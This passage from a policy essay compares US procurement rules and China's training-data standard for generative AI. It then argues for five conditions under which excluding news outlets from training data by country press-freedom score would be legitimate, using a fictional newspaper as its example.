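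In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, proposed a stricter contract clause. The draft, as quoted by the American law firm Venable (2026), barred contractors from embedding partisan or ideological judgements through methods that included "training data selection". Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, note that the GSA could also test models against undisclosed benchmarks. Under that draft, a contractor who excluded newspapers by V-Dem score would have taken a real legal risk.

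The final clause is milder. The GSA dropped the ban on embedding ideological judgements, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to design and train a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may still test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use of a model at any time. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a deviation from the GSA's existing rules, with formal rulemaking to follow. A cautious supplier can't ignore the neutrality principle, because the July 2025 order still contains it.

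**China's screening of sources.** China regulates training data far more directly. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require public services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and use data from lawful sources. Companies must explain their training data to inspectors and work to improve its "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". The American order also calls for accuracy and objectivity, so those terms don't distinguish the two systems.

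The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, turns this into a procedure. Before collecting from a source, which can be a single web domain, a company takes a random sample of its content. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company may not use the source. The company samples again after collection and applies the same limit. It must then filter what remains. When an inspector checks at least 4,000 of the remaining items by hand, no more than 4% should fail.

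The standard lists 29 kinds of unacceptable content. Many would concern any developer, such as racial discrimination, pornography, invasion of privacy and breach of copyright. Other bans protect the state, including those on inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and "harming the national image". An exiled Chinese newspaper could easily exceed the limit. If one article in fifteen counted as harming the national image, the share would be 6.7% and the developer would have to exclude the whole site, including the acceptable articles.

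The rule on sources gives no minimum sample, so chance can also affect whether a site passes. A site where 4% of pages are unacceptable should pass, but it would fail about 21% of the time with a sample of 100 pages and about 5% of the time with a sample of 1,000.

It's hard to say how strictly companies follow the standard. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, writes in the introduction to its translation that enforcement of the stricter measures is uncertain, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete. CSET also translated an earlier draft, under the title *Cybersecurity Technology*, and judged that it was mainly about stopping models from producing content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

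### What separates the Chinese rule from a private list

The Chinese procedure is in one respect fairer than a filter by country score, because a company has to sample a website's pages before rejecting it. A curation team using country scores can reject the *Courier* because of Kestria's score, without reading any of its articles. Anyone who objects to the Chinese rule but accepts the private list therefore needs a reason other than the quality of the evidence.

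One possible difference is coercion. The Chinese state can punish a company that ignores its rules, whereas a private laboratory decides only for itself, and a competitor may train on whatever it leaves out. This difference is important, but it can shrink. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek's developer all helped to draft the Chinese standard, so the line between state and company isn't sharp even there. A government can also press a private company to do what the government could not do itself, and an exclusion list that a laboratory drew up to please a ministry would not really be a private decision. Jack Balkin's *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018) describes how states control speech by pressing the companies that carry it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech on their behalf. Such pressure is harder to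 identify when officials only hint at it or are also large customers.

The two rules may also differ in purpose. China's rule protects a government from its critics, while a propaganda filter removes what governments say about themselves. That is a good reason to prefer the propaganda filter, and it would justify removing government newspapers alone, but it doesn't justify a cut-off that also removes the *Courier*. A reporter whose article about the minister is excluded from the training data is no better off because the company meant to weaken the minister.

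It also matters who decides what counts as unacceptable and whether they benefit. China's government defines harm to the national image and benefits most from the definition. Nobody can use the standard against state newspapers for flattering the government. A private laboratory has less to gain from excluding Kestria, but its choices can follow the same pattern. An American company that removed foreign state media but kept its own government's would be helping the state with the most power over it, perhaps unintentionally. Its list would then seem political too, like the Chinese one.

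Finally, people can contest a private list. An American newspaper may attack a laboratory's choice of sources, and a rival laboratory may advertise different sources. The Chinese measures give users a right to complain about a service, but an exiled newspaper couldn't use it to argue that criticism of the Party is healthy. This seems the most important difference, because a wrong or self-serving list can be corrected if people are free to object to it. But a private list has this advantage only if people know about it, and a secret one is harder to challenge than China's published standard.

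So a list is not legitimate just because a private company made it. It can differ from the Chinese rule in how the company draws it up and whether outsiders can challenge it.

### Conditions for a legitimate procedure

The arguments above suggest five conditions. They resemble the *Santa Clara Principles* (2018), in which civil society groups asked social media companies to publish figures on removals, notify the people affected and give them a right of appeal. A curation team that uses an index cut-off would easily meet some of the five conditions but would not meet others at all.

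**Published criteria.** People can't contest a rule they don't know about. The team would have to publish the name and edition of the index, the cut-off, its rule for assigning websites to countries and the resulting list of domains. It should also explain, in its own name, why it chose that cut-off. Using an index helps meet this requirement, because V-Dem, Freedom House and RSF all publish their results and at least an outline of their methods. The rule for assigning websites needs as much attention as the cut-off, because it determines whether an exiled newsroom such as Meduza counts as Latvian or Russian.

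Applying the rule equally to the developer's own government guards against the self-interest that makes the Chinese rule so objectionable. A team can easily meet a formal version of this requirement by writing its rule without naming any country, fixing it before the next edition of the index comes out, and accepting the result if its own country falls below the line. V-Dem's decision to stop classifying the United States as a liberal democracy would have tested an American company that kept only the press of liberal democracies, because the company would have had to exclude its own country's press.

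However, a country score can't meet the condition in substance, because once a country is above the cut-off, all its outlets stay in, including any that its government directs. State Media Monitor now classes the agency that runs Voice of America as state-controlled, but a filter with its cut-off at RSF's "difficult" category would keep the agency's pages because the United States ranks 64th. The same filter would exclude Kestria's government daily, so it would treat two governments' own newsrooms differently. A Chinese company would have the reverse problem, since nearly any cut-off would require it to exclude its own country's press, which its government would be very unlikely to allow.

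The *Courier*'s staff are best placed to know that a label is wrong, so a fair procedure would notify them of it and decide any appeal before training begins, because a later appeal can't put the articles into a finished model. Someone other than the curation team should decide the appeal, as the Oversight Board does for Meta.

A country cut-off leaves an excluded newspaper with almost no grounds for appeal. The *Courier* could show that it is independent, that its reporters went to jail for their work and that every article is accurate, but none of this would be relevant. It could argue only that it isn't Kestrian or that RSF made a mistake about Kestria. An appeal is useful only if evidence about the newspaper can change the outcome. But a company that accepted such evidence would be judging outlets individually and using the country score only as a first guess.

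Appeals have limits. Evelyn Douek argued in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that reviewing individual decisions afterwards is a poor way to control companies that make millions of them, and that regulators should look at how the whole system works. The newspapers that most need to appeal may also be the least able to, because they are small, work in other languages or have never heard of the company. Publicity can also put a newspaper in danger, since Kestria's police may investigate the *Courier* if an American company announces that it has proved its independence from the state. A newspaper should be able to ask for a confidential decision, and the company should check samples of excluded text without waiting for complaints.

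An exclusion list needs regular review because index scores and methods change. Checking each new edition of the index isn't enough, because the team also needs to know how much of the removed text came from a state and whether the model improved, and no index measures either. An expiry date would help because somebody would have to defend the filter again to keep it. OMB's memo, for example, lapses after two years unless the office extends it. A company could give an exclusion list the same lifespan, or require a new decision before each major training run.

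International human rights law allows a state to restrict expression only where this is necessary for a legitimate aim, and courts usually take necessity to rule out measures harsher than the aim requires. The rule binds states, but David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, recommended in a 2018 report that social media companies adopt the same standards. A curation team that followed this standard would ask what harm it wants to prevent and whether something milder than exclusion would prevent it. If the harm is that readers can't see whose view they are getting, a source label might be enough. If one side's text outnumbers the other's, the team could add independent reporting. If the harm comes from a known network of fake news sites, blocking those sites is proportionate because little of value is lost.

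No experiment yet shows that either exclusion or the milder options work on state media, but exclusion does more damage if the label is wrong. A country cut-off excludes every outlet in a country, using evidence that isn't about any individual outlet. The case for it would be stronger in a country such as Eritrea, which has no independent press left for a milder measure to spare. Even there, a team could list the state's outlets by name in an afternoon, so that any independent outlet that appeared later would not be excluded.
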